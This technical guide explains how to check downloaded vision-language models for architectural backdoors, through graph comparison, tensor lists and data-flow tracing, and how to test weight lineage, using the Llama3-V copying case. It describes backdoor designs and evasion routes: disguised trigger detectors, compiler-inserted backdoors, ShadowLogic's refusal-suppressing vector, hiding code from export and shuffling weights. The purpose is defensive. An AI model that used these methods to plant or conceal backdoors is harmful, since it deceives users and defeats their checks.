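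Scanning for known detector designs instead is impractical because there are too many. Langford and colleagues built their detectors from NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1 and can be combined to represent any logical rule. An automated search found 1,067 exact and 7,709 approximate ways to make a NAND gate with just four mathematical operations, and the number grows rapidly with more operations.

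Some scanners look for architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues report that Protect AI's scanner has signatures for detecting them in models saved as ONNX or TensorFlow graphs, but those signatures are not designed for Python modeling files.

Code review also cannot find a backdoor that training has put into the weights. Semgrep, which makes one of the scanners that Siddiq and colleagues used, acknowledges in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* that there is no reliable way to detect such backdoors. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* also describes static code analysis, which examines code without running it, as poorly suited to finding them.

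Even a perfect review of the Python files can miss an architectural backdoor added in a later step. ImpNet describes an attack in which a compromised compiler inserts the trigger detector while converting the model into the form that the computer runs. The source code remains clean, so the reviewer would have to examine the compiled model to find the added operations.

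## Comparing the computation with the described architecture

Code review depends on a person noticing a few harmless-looking lines. A program can instead extract the model's computational graph and list where it differs from the graph that the paper and configuration describe. The disguised trigger detector shown earlier adds eight operations to the graph, and the program lists them regardless of how the variables are named. A backdoor in the weights adds no operations, so this comparison cannot find it.

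### The procedure

1. Build the expected graph from the paper and the original configuration, preferably with a reference implementation.
2. Export the graph of the delivered model.
3. Put both graphs into a common form.
4. Compare the operations, connections, tensor shapes, stored constants and parameter counts.
5. Find a reason for every remaining difference.

Building the expected graph doesn't require the weights. PyTorch can create a model that records the size of every tensor but stores no values, which needs little memory. If there is no reference implementation, somebody has to write one from the technical report. A new VLM often reuses a known image encoder and language model, so only the connecting module and the places where it attaches may be new.

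To export the delivered model, the user runs it on a sample input while a program records each operation. This executes the provider's code, so it should happen on an isolated machine. The user should export the version that will run. If that is an ONNX file, the graph to check is the one in that file, even if the repository also has clean Python code.

The common form is necessary because honest implementations differ. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, give an example from GPT-2, an early language model. One of its layers multiplies an input a by a matrix c and adds a vector b. Transformers uses an operation called addmm for this, while vLLM uses one called linear and stores the matrix with its rows and columns swapped (written cᵀ):

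addmm(b, a, c) = a·c + b

linear(a, cᵀ, b) = a·(cᵀ)ᵀ + b = a·c + b

The results are the same, but a naive comparison would report a different operation and a tensor of the wrong shape. The comparison program needs a rule for each pair of equivalent operations.

Suppose that somebody has put the disguised detector into one language-model layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a steering vector of 4,096 numbers. Once both graphs are in a common form, the comparison gives these results:

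| What to compare | Effect of the detector |
|---|---|
| Operations | Eight more: two subtractions, two multiplications, an absolute value, a sigmoid, a maximum and an addition |
| Connections | A new path from the token identifiers into the middle of the language model |
| Tensor shapes | No change to the existing tensors |
| Stored constants | Two more: the trigger's number and the steering vector |
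| Parameter count | 4,097 more, or no change if the count includes only values that training updates |

Matching shapes are weak evidence on their own. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou et al., 2025) describes a bug in Amazon's software that put numbers in the wrong places but still produced the expected shape. Suppose a batch contains two requests, A and B, of three words each, and the software stores the results in the order A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3. Cutting this list into two rows of three gives the right shape, but the first row is A1, B1, A2, which mixes the two requests. The correct code makes three rows of two and then swaps rows and columns.

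### Counting the numbers in LLaVA's connecting module

LLaVA's connecting module turns vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096 and then passes them through a second layer of the same width. Each layer has a matrix of weights and one bias, an added constant, for each output. The module should therefore contain four tensors:

| Tensor | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, weights | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,194,304 |
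| First layer, biases | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Second layer, weights | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Second layer, biases | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Total | | 20,979,712 |

The nonlinear function between the layers has no parameters. If the downloaded module has a different number of parameters than the description implies, either the module differs from the description or the user has misread the description.

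A parameter count for the whole model is much less useful than a list of its named tensors. A steering vector of 4,096 numbers makes up about 0.00006% of a model with seven billion parameters, too little to change a rounded total. In a list of named tensors, it appears as a separate entry that the reference implementation doesn't have. LLaVA-1.5-7B has fewer than 700 named tensors, so a script can compare the two lists almost instantly. A safetensors file begins with the name, type and shape of every tensor it contains, so the script can read the list without running any model code.

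Weight files don't include constants that are written in the Python code or that the code calculates when the model loads. If the code adds a steering vector, the exported graph must contain either the vector's numbers or the operations that produce them. The user should compare the constants in the exported graph with those in the weight file and explain every one that appears only in the graph. Many will be harmless, such as position tables that the code calculates from a published formula.

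An attacker can also avoid adding a tensor by reusing numbers already in the model, such as a row from the table of word vectors. Both lists would then match the reference, but comparing the graphs would still reveal the new connection from that table to a later layer.

### Following the token identifiers

The most direct way for a text trigger to reach its detector is through the token identifiers. An ordinary language model uses these identifiers once, to look up a vector for each token, and then works only with the vectors. The data-flow check starts at the identifiers and lists every other operation that reads them or any value calculated from them, apart from the vectors.

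VLMs complicate the check because they have good reasons to use the identifiers again:

| Use of the token identifiers | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the vector for each token | Yes | Yes |
| Find the positions reserved for the image | Yes | Yes |
| Work out positions, including rows and columns within the image | No | Yes |
| Select where to add image features in the first three language-model layers | No | Yes |

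The last use closely resembles a steering backdoor. At each of these layers, Qwen3-VL replaces the hidden state h with h + m·v, where v contains image features and m is 1 at image positions and 0 elsewhere. Briglia and colleagues' backdoor replaces h with h + s·T(x). In both cases, whether the model adds something to a hidden state depends on a comparison with the token identifiers.

A reviewer can tell Qwen3-VL from the disguised detector by checking what each one compares and adds. Qwen3-VL compares the identifiers with the published number of its image placeholder, and adds values from the image encoder only at the image positions. The disguised detector compares the identifiers with an unexplained number and adds a stored constant at every position. A rule against using identifiers after the lookup would work reasonably well for LLaVA if it allowed for placing the image, but it would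 reject the genuine Qwen3-VL. The user therefore needs a list of permitted uses for each architecture, taken from a reference implementation.

Küchler and colleagues automated this kind of tracing in a tool they wrote to find leaks between users. The tool numbers the users in a batch and labels every value in the graph with the lowest and highest numbers among the users who could have influenced it. If a value from user 1, labelled (1, 1), is combined with a value from user 3, labelled (3, 3), the result is labelled (1, 3), and the tool reports a leak because the two numbers differ. Storing two numbers takes much less memory than storing a full list of users. Analysing even the most complex models took under 30 minutes on a server with 32 virtual processors.

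The same approach could track token identifiers instead of users, though this would require a new tool. The tool would have to stop passing on the label at the word vectors, because otherwise almost every later value would carry it. But each token always has the same word vector, so a detector could recognise the trigger from its vector without reading the identifiers, and the tracing would miss it. A verifier therefore has to combine the tracing with the search for unexplained sequences of operations that have no learned weights.

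Input size is another difficulty. Küchler and colleagues advise checking every version of a model that a company deploys, because a backdoor could activate only at a particular input size. Qwen3-VL accepts images of many sizes and turns them into different numbers of tokens, so a check at one size leaves many others untested.

### Tools that compare two implementations

Zhan and colleagues' tool, EMERGE, runs the Transformers and vLLM versions of the same model on the same input and looks for intermediate results that agree. For each matching pair, it looks for a rule that explains why the two results should always agree, such as the one for addmm and linear. It checks the rule with a solver, a program that searches for logical proofs, or tests it on random inputs if the operations are too complicated for the solver. If it cannot connect the two final outputs in this way, it reports the earliest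 difference it could not explain.

EMERGE matched the two versions for models from the GPT-2, Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. This took between 11 seconds and just under six minutes on a server with 2 TB of memory and an 80 GB graphics processor. The solver proved 64 of the 86 rules EMERGE used across these models, and the other 22 passed random tests.

It also found 10 of 13 known bugs, including one in vLLM's version of Qwen2-VL and one in the vision part of Llama 4, and eight unreported bugs. One of the unreported bugs was in vLLM's code for the original Qwen model, which lacked a step that rescales part of the computation for long prompts. The two libraries therefore computed different things under the same model name. If a delivered graph differs from a reference implementation, the error may be in the reference.

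These results are encouraging, but the five families with a complete match were all language models, and the bugs were accidental. A deliberate backdoor might be harder to detect. EMERGE compares two results only if they depend on the same inputs and stored tensors, so an extra steering vector should prevent a match and raise an alarm. A backdoor that reused the existing tensors could avoid this. EMERGE might then compare the altered and original layers on random inputs, and the layers would agree unless those inputs contained the trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 1,000 random tokens would include a particular token about 3% of the time and a particular two-token sequence about once in a million tries.

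Two of the three bugs that EMERGE missed were in branches of the code that the test inputs never triggered. If a detector is an ordinary "if" statement, exporting the model with a clean sample can leave the malicious branch out of the graph. Newer PyTorch exporters stop or split the graph when a branch depends on the values in a tensor, and the user should read the code at each such point. The disguised detector has no branch and runs on every input, so it appears in the graph whichever sample the user chooses. Samples should still include text alone, one image, several images and a long prompt, because honest models often use different code for each.

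PyTorch has functions that check whether a model is being exported, and legitimate libraries use them to avoid operations that export doesn't support. A dishonest provider could use them to leave a backdoor out of the exported graph. The user can search the code for these functions or, better, run the exported graph instead of the original code.

**Custom kernels.** A kernel is a small program for a graphics processor, and a custom kernel often combines several operations for speed. For example, vLLM performs attention in a single kernel, which appears in the graph as one node, so the comparison can't check the operations inside it. The Transformers library can usually run a slower version of attention built from standard operations, which appear separately in the graph. But this checks only the slower version, so the user has to either run the model with that version or trust the kernel.

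### Why proving that a model has no backdoor is harder

Scalify, a tool by Zulkifli and colleagues, can compare graphs for much larger models, and checked Llama-3.1-405B within minutes on an ordinary machine. They built it to confirm that a model split across many processors still computes the same thing as the single-processor version. Because large models repeat the same kind of layer many times, Scalify analyses one layer and reuses the result for the others. It also uses general rules for rewriting operations, whereas earlier tools turned the whole computation into equations for a solver, which could take days for very large models.

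Scalify found 17 of 19 known bugs and five new ones in Amazon's software. It can fail to match two equivalent graphs, but if its rules are correct, it should not match two that differ. This is a stronger guarantee than EMERGE gives, because some of EMERGE's rules rest on random tests. Scalify achieves it partly because its task is easier, since both graphs come from the same software and share most of their structure.

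Both tools establish only that two graphs compute the same thing. If the reference also contains the backdoor, the graphs match and the backdoor remains.

Proving that a graph has no backdoor would remove the need for a clean reference, but existing methods cannot do this for a VLM. According to Childress and colleagues, formal verification tools run out of time or memory, or give results too vague to use, beyond roughly ten million parameters. LLaVA-1.5-7B is about 700 times larger. These tools also check only whether any input very close to a normal one activates the hidden branch. For an image, "very close" can mean that no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount, so the check would not cover a visible mark in the corner or an extra word in the question.

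### Backdoors that a compiler adds

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) built the compiler attack mentioned earlier by modifying TVM, a widely used compiler for AI models. Because the modified compiler adds the backdoor, a graph exported before compilation will match the description.

The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, it can be the distances between successive uses of the word "and". With seven distances of one to nine tokens each, there are 9⁷, or 4,782,969, possible patterns, and the researchers found no example of theirs in Wikipedia. For pictures, they used a pattern 10 pixels square in three colour channels, which allows 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, too many for anyone to try them all. The attack worked on every triggered input and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. The researchers tested the attack on image classifiers and on BERT, an older language model,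 but not on VLMs.

Clifford and colleagues then examined the compiled BERT model with Ghidra, a program for analysing software without its source code. The overall structure was unchanged, but one function of around 12,000 lines had grown by about 600 and called three new functions. The names of the new functions gave clues to their purpose, but an attacker could remove them, and 114 other functions in the file already had generic names. The researchers concluded that finding such a backdoor is generally impractical unless the investigator already knows the exact attack.

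The researchers advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that nobody can verify. A user who compiles a model should also keep the graph in a readable form if possible, so that they can compare it with the graph from before compilation. TVM can either save the graph as text and compile only the individual operations, or turn everything into one program. The researchers chose the second option for their attack because it makes the graph much harder to reconstruct.

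They also suggest running each input twice, once with a little random noise meant to destroy the trigger, and comparing the answers. This doubles the computation, and they expect an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

### Backdoors in exported graphs

If a model is already in a graph format such as ONNX, an attacker can edit the file with standard tools and doesn't need to control a compiler. The security company HiddenLayer announced an attack of this kind, called ShadowLogic, in October 2024. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) applied it to two language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, in *ShadowLogic*. They added a trigger detector and a vector that suppresses refusals, without changing the trained weights.

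Before the change, neither model complied with any of the harmful requests in the test. After the change, Phi-3 complied with 62% of them and Llama with 70% when the trigger was present. The altered models took about 1.2% longer to answer, or roughly 5 milliseconds on a 400-millisecond response, which few users would notice.

HiddenLayer (2024) said in its announcement that ShadowLogic backdoors survive fine-tuning. In the paper, however, Schulz and colleagues only consider this plausible for language models. They did not test it there, and base their view on a similar backdoor that survived in an image model.

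A language model normally reads the prompt once and keeps intermediate results in a cache while it writes the answer. ShadowLogic uses this cache to record that the trigger has appeared. The data-flow check therefore has to treat the cache as another input and look for any operation that reads it outside the attention step.

Schulz and colleagues describe ordinary model checksums as ineffective against the attack, but this is true only of checksums that cover the weights alone. ONNX can store a large model's weights in a separate file, and the attack might leave that file unchanged.

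They recommend computing a checksum of the graph itself, keeping a public register of these checksums for trusted models, and automatically comparing graphs before each deployment. Comparing graphs is the most practical of these for an individual user, because the constants and control operations that ShadowLogic adds stand out next to a clean export. A register would be harder to maintain, because different versions of an export program can produce different graphs from the same model.

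Legitimate optimisation and compression create the same problem. Optimisers merge operations and remove unnecessary ones, and compression adds steps that convert numbers between formats. Some of these changes also affect the model's outputs. Schulz and colleagues cite tests of ONNX's optimiser on more than 500 models, in which nearly 30% of the classifiers changed in accuracy. The accidental leaks between users that Küchler and colleagues found also came from a standard compression step. A difference therefore needs an explanation even when it comes from a trusted tool.

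For a converted model, the user can repeat the conversion from the original and compare the two graphs. This is easier than reproducing the file byte for byte, because small differences in rounding change the stored numbers but not the graph's operations or connections.

### Alerts from the Protect AI scan

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), which describes the scan of 4.47 million model versions mentioned earlier, also gives no separate count of architectural alerts. One item is titled "Identified additional architectural backdoors", but its text only describes support for more file formats.

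Childress and colleagues also mention 57 suspect ONNX graphs, citing a separate Protect AI publication. They describe the company's findings both as confirmed and as only suspicious, and the scanner's definition of the problem supports the second description. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, which explains the alert, describes an architectural backdoor as typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output. Models without a backdoor can also have such a path.

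One disputed alert is for potion-base-8M, a small model that turns text into vectors. In the Hugging Face discussion *security warning on model.onnx*, the user hugging-joe asked the developers about the warning. They replied that it was probably a false positive caused by the model's unusual structure, and linked to their conversion code. This is plausible because the model does little more than look up word vectors and average them, which leaves a very short path from input to output.

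Other alerts also look more like the result of unusual designs than of attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* and *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* list the same alert for two small models that play simple games. The names of these models and of the flagged SoccerTwos file match practice environments in Unity's ML-Agents, a toolkit popular with students. A shared export format is a more likely explanation than separate attacks on three practice models. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* lists this alert for an NVIDIA model in July 2026. All these entries have the result "Suspicious".

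To confirm an attack, someone would need to find an input that activates the path and show that it changes the output in a way the design does not explain. A second company, JFrog, has a category for the problem, *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs*, but its description gives no examples from real repositories.

Palo Alto Networks suggests inspecting a flagged model in Netron, a program that draws computational graphs. Viewing the graph works for a small classifier, but a VLM's graph can have thousands of nodes, so comparing it automatically with a clean graph is more practical. Many VLMs have no saved graph for these detectors to examine, so the absence of an alert gives most VLM users little reassurance.

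### Descriptions that fit more than one graph

Published descriptions are often too vague to determine a single graph. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that even LeNet5 and ResNet, two of the best-known image classifiers, are available in several versions with small differences that can affect performance. Similarly, describing LLaVA's connecting module as two layers with a nonlinear function between them leaves open whether the layers have biases. The module would have 20,971,520 parameters without biases instead of 20,979,712, so in this case the weight file shows whether they are present.

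The parameter count cannot identify the nonlinear function, because the function has no parameters. Many models use GELU, which has an exact form and a faster approximation, and a paper that mentions only "GELU" is compatible with both. For an input of 1, the exact form gives 0.8413 and the approximation gives 0.8412. One of the known bugs in Zhan and colleagues' test was a mismatch between these two forms in Google's Gemma model.

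The configuration file or a reference implementation often fills in such details. If neither does, the user can ask the provider and record the answer. A provider can rarely use this kind of ambiguity to justify a trigger detector, since no reasonable reading of "two layers with a GELU between them" includes a comparison with token 1967. An unspecified "gate" or "adaptive bias" in the description is more of a problem, because the provider could later claim that the hidden operations were part of the published design.

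## Comparing the weights with the stated base model

A model's computational graph can match its description even if its weights come from an undisclosed source. A provider who describes a model as "a compressed copy of Qwen3-VL-8B" or "our own model built on Llama 3" is making a claim about its weights, which users can test if the base model is public. Hugging Face doesn't require publishers to name the base model, and nobody verifies what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parent.

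The two claims need different tests. A compressed copy should equal the base model apart from rounding, so even a small edit should be visible. A model built on Llama 3 may differ from it in every weight, so the user can only test whether the weights are too similar for the models to have been trained separately.

### Copies and mechanical conversions

1. Download the base model from its original provider and confirm its checksums.
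2. Match the tensors by name and shape, and reverse any documented rearrangement.
3. Check that every tensor the conversion left uncompressed is identical in both models.
4. Compress the base model with an independently obtained copy of the stated tool, using the same settings.
5. Compare the result with the downloaded copy, and record the largest and the typical difference for each tensor.

Legitimate conversions often rearrange weights. For Llama-type models, the standard GGUF converter reorders the rows of two attention matrices, and a program that ignored this would report large differences between identical weights. Bin Adil and Aamir reversed the reordering in a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B and compared it with the original. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the copy scored 0.998 and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

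This example shows how to tell rounding from an edit. Suppose a converter stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, multiplied by a step size. The largest weight in both tensors below is 0.140, so the step is 0.140 / 7 = 0.02. Rounding to the nearest step cannot move a weight by more than half a step, or 0.01.

| Tensor | Base model | User's own conversion | Downloaded copy | Largest difference, copy and base |
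|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.140, −0.052, 0.085, −0.118 | 0.14, −0.06, 0.08, −0.12 | 0.14, −0.06, 0.08, −0.12 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.140, 0.031, −0.097, 0.066 | 0.14, 0.04, −0.10, 0.06 | 0.14, 0.10, −0.10, 0.06 | 0.069 |

Every difference in tensor A is within the limit. In tensor B, the second weight differs from the original by 0.069, almost seven times the limit, so somebody must have changed it. Even the smallest possible edit to this weight, from 0.04 to 0.02, would exceed the limit, because 0.02 is 0.011 away from the original 0.031.

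Comparing errors matrix by matrix can reveal an edit to one matrix that an average over the whole model would hide. If rounding errors are spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, their typical size (the root mean square) is 0.02 / √12, or about 0.0058. Suppose that a model has 252 compressed matrices and an edit raises the typical error in one of them to 0.020. That is more than three times the error in the others, but the average over all 252 rises by only about 1%. Recording the largest difference in each matrix also helps, because changing a few weights among several million hardly affects the typical error.

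The half-step limit applies only to simple rounding. In one common 8-bit floating-point format, the steps are wider for larger numbers, and rounding can change a weight by up to about 6%. Other methods, such as GPTQ, use sample data to adjust some weights to compensate for rounding errors in others. The user then needs the same sample data to repeat the conversion. Without it, they can check that the errors have a plausible size but cannot rule out a small edit.

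If only a few tensors differ, the model is not a purely mechanical conversion. The difference may be innocent, since some fine-tuning methods that save compute also change only selected matrices. But the repackager should be able to say which matrices changed and why.

### How lineage tests work

Models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with unrelated weights, even if they share an architecture and training data. Fine-tuning starts from finished weights and usually moves them only a little. Cosine similarity is a simple way to measure what remains. For two lists of weights, a and b, it is

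cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| · |b|),

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. If the base weights are (3, −1, 2) and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, −0.9, 1.8), the similarity is 0.998. The similarity between the base weights and (−1, 2, 2.5) is zero. Three numbers could easily agree by chance, but millions of them almost never do.

Other measures are harder to interpret without scores from unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how the spread of the attention weights varied from layer to layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the models. Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen. People argued over the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores for unrelated pairs, which were roughly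 0.3 to 0.7.

### A quick test from samples of the weights

Bin Adil and Aamir's program, modelDNA, tests a model's lineage without downloading the whole model. It samples 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each large matrix, at positions that depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so it samples models of the same shape at the same positions. For a model with seven billion parameters, the program reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB. This takes about two minutes and needs no graphics processor.

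The program combines cosine similarity with three other measures: the spread of the weights in each layer, the small vectors that rescale data between layers, and the singular values of some matrices. Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions, and they stay the same if someone reorders its rows. The program turns the four measures into a probability and reports a match at 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it abstains and describes the evidence as suggestive.

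Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 language models with documented parents and on 107 unrelated pairs. It ranked the right parent first all 13 times and produced no false matches. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.660. The sample is small. Even if the 107 pairs were independent, the true rate of false matches could still be up to about 3%.

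Bin Adil and Aamir left two harder cases out of the score. The program could not unpack a copy compressed with GPTQ and gave no verdict, although it still ranked the true parent first. For SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, it returned "no match" and reported the different number of layers. Bin Adil and Aamir count this as correct behaviour, but a user would be wrong to conclude from "no match" that the model was independent.

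The program is also a poor way to check that a model is only a compressed copy. At 4 bits or fewer, rounding changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the program cannot tell the two apart. It labelled Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tuned model, as a compressed copy because its similarity to Llama 2 was 0.9998. Since the program reads only about 2% of the data, it could also easily miss an edit to a few weights. Repeating the conversion and comparing all the weights avoids both problems.

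modelDNA is more useful for merges, in which someone blends the weights of several models. A merged tensor is roughly a weighted sum of its parents' tensors, so the program can estimate the proportions. For Monarch-7B, a blend of three models in published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The user has to supply the list of possible parents, and if the true one is missing, the estimates do not describe the recipe.

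### A test that resists rearranged weights

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its internal units by shuffling the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next in the same way. The model still gives the same answers, but its weights are in different positions. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, did this to fine-tuned versions of four public language models. The shuffled models' cosine similarity to their base models fell by 0.93 to 0.99.

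Thakur and Khoury avoid the problem by multiplying the two matrices together. In most modern models, each block adds a correction to its input, and two matrices, W_in and W_out, do much of the work of calculating it. The test uses their product, M = W_out · W_in. If P is a shuffle and Pᵀ reverses it, then

(W_out · Pᵀ) · (P · W_in) = W_out · W_in,

so the shuffle has no effect on M. Unrelated models still have something in common here, because training tends to build up the numbers on the diagonal of M. The test removes this shared part by subtracting the average of the diagonal from each number on it. For example:

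M = [−3, 1; 2, −1]

The diagonal numbers are −3 and −1, with an average of −2. Subtracting −2 from each leaves

R = [−1, 1; 2, 1].

The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices, after the program has worked out which blocks correspond.

Thakur and Khoury tested the score on 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of GPT-2-style language models with about 30 million parameters. It separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly in both sets. Among the language models, the lowest score for a related pair was 0.855, with 70% of the weights deleted, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.004. Ordinary cosine similarity also separated both sets perfectly, so the more complex score is worth using only when someone may have disguised the weights.

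They also compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models of the same shape. Two close descendants scored 0.995 and 0.996. CodeLlama, which had much more training after Llama 2, scored 0.336. The seven independent models scored 0.0004 or less. The gap is wide, but the smallest possible p-value depends on the number of independent models compared. With seven, it is 1/8, or 12.5%.

The test gives no result if the models differ in width or number of layers, and it can't show which model came first. Thakur and Khoury also found, in an experiment on small networks, that the test can be beaten by adjusting the weights specifically to lower the score. Lowering it to the level of an unrelated model increased the network's loss, the error that training minimises, by only 1.5%.

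### Tests that use only the model's answers

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of possible ancestors instead of a single one. The suspect model and every model on the list continue the same 100,000 unfinished sentences. The method measures how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's, then shuffles these distances among the candidates many times to see how often chance alone would produce a distance as small as the smallest one. If this is rare enough, the method moves the closest candidate to a set of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest, until no remaining candidate stands out.

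As the number of prompts grows, the set is mathematically guaranteed to contain every true ancestor on the list with at least a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. In tests on 455 language models with up to three billion parameters, the set included both true ancestors 96% of the time when the list had 50 candidates, and contained 2.1 models on average. The guarantee does not cover ancestors missing from the list, and an empty set means only that the program found no link to the models on it. Results levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, depending on the number of ancestors, so a trial with a few hundred would be less reliable.

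Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, need far fewer questions because they choose multiple-choice questions that the base model consistently and confidently gets wrong and that an unrelated model answers differently. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, which any good model might give. With 40 such questions, each asked with the options in different orders, the test found 87.8% of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The test set had 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not test it against a provider who had trained a model to evade it.

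They also count a distilled model, which learns by imitating another model's answers, as related to its teacher. Thakur and Khoury count a distilled model as unrelated if it started from fresh weights. Both definitions are reasonable, but a provider who says "built on Llama 3" normally means the model started from Llama 3's weights, and similar answers cannot establish that.

### Testing the parts of a vision-language model

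None of these four studies reports a lineage test on a VLM, or on a VLM's image encoder or connecting module alone. Thakur and Khoury come closest, having confirmed that the diagonal pattern appears in ViT-B/16, an image model similar to many VLM encoders, but they did not test its lineage. In their lineage tests on ResNet-18 image classifiers, related models scored at least 0.695 and unrelated ones at most 0.004.

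A user can still apply the tests to each part. If someone describes a VLM as their own work built on Llama 3, its language model should resemble Llama 3, and its image encoder should resemble the encoder they name. The connecting module shouldn't resemble anyone else's, because developers usually train it from scratch. Thakur and Khoury's test doesn't apply to a module like LLaVA's, which has no skip connection around its two layers, but ordinary cosine similarity works if nobody has rearranged the weights. Error rates measured on language models may not hold for VLMs, so the user should also run each comparison on a few VLMs of known origin.

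### What a confirmed ancestor leaves open

A model derived from its stated base can still carry a backdoor. Fine-tuning may change the weights very little, as the similarity of 0.9998 between Nous-Hermes and Llama 2 shows, so comparing weights could give the same result for a repackager who trained in a hidden response as for an honest one. Finding such a response requires searching for triggers or for traces of a backdoor in the weights.

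The backdoor could also come from the base model. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that vulnerabilities pass only from parent to child, so someone tracing a fault needs to know which model came first. Their method relies on a model assigning higher probabilities to text it has trained on, a tendency its descendants inherit. Across 25 family trees of language models, it identified the right parent 74% of the time when it had examples from the fine-tuning data. Release dates are often a simpler way to tell which model came first.

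If a provider says it trained a model from scratch, there is no stated base to compare the weights with. The provider can support the claim with training records. Finding no match in a reference set of known models is only weak evidence for it, since the true base may be private, missing from the set or have weights of a different shape. Even if the result is correct, it doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor.

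### Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5

In one case, a VLM's stated base was correct but its stated origin was false. Aksh Garg, Siddharth Sharma and Mustafa Aljadery released Llama3-V on 29 May 2024, according to Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024). They described it as a combination of Llama 3 8B and the image encoder SigLIP. Within days, pzc163 (2024), in *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, accused them of copying an earlier VLM from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest.

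The first evidence came from files other than the weights. pzc163 reported that the two models had the same structure and configuration, and that their code differed mainly in formatting and variable names. Llama3-V's tokenizer also contained special tokens that the MiniCPM team had invented. Llama3-V's developers replied that the tokenizer came from the older MiniCPM-V 2, but that model has a different tokenizer file and came out before Llama 3. This was strong evidence of copied code, but it did not show where the weights came from, because anyone can train new weights with somebody else's code.

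The MiniCPM team then renamed the parameters in Llama3-V's weights and could run the model with their own code and configuration. This showed that the tensors had compatible shapes and worked together in MiniCPM's design, but a model trained separately with the same code would also have run.

Llama3-V's ability to read characters written on bamboo during China's Warring States period was harder to explain, because the MiniCPM team had trained their own model to do this using scans they had labelled themselves and never released. The team tested about 1,000 of these images and found that Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave identical answers for 87% of them. No other pair of Llama 3-based VLMs in the test gave any identical answers.

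The errors are stronger evidence than the total. Llama3-V got 236 images wrong and MiniCPM 194, and 182 of these were the same images. If there were exactly 1,000 images, both models were right on 752, so the other 118 or so identical answers must have been identical mistakes. Two models trained separately might both fail on the same characters, but they would be unlikely to give the same wrong answer so often.

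The team also added random noise to MiniCPM's weights and got almost the same results as with Llama3-V. *Compare MiniCPM and LLaMa3V weights* (TomoshibiAkira, 2024) provides a script for comparing the two models tensor by tensor. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* reports that the differences between the weights looked like random noise with an average near zero and a standard deviation of 0.0014. BestHub is a repost, so this figure needs checking against the weights. The MiniCPM team had an interest in the outcome, but others could repeat the tests because the team uploaded a copy of Llama3-V after its developers hid the original.

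Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reports that Garg and Sharma admitted on 2 June that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's. They apologised the next day for not verifying that the work was original. According to China Daily, Sharma wrote on X that Aljadery had written the code and had not answered a request for the training code. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that Garg and Sharma also announced the model's withdrawal. These statements don't explain how the weights were produced, so the case for copied weights depends on the technical evidence.

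Today's tests could have produced that evidence in minutes. If the weights in a typical matrix have a standard deviation of 0.02, adding noise of 0.0014 would leave a cosine similarity of about 0.998, the same as for the 4-bit copy of Mistral. Thakur and Khoury's score also stayed at 0.97 or above when they added noise to small networks.

But Llama3-V would have passed a test against its stated base alone. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 was itself built on Llama 3, so the copied language model would have matched Llama 3, as Llama3-V's developers claimed. The user would also have had to compare Llama3-V with other VLMs built on Llama 3. The connecting module would have been the best part to compare, because MiniCPM's developers had trained it themselves, while both projects could honestly have started from the same public language model and image encoder.

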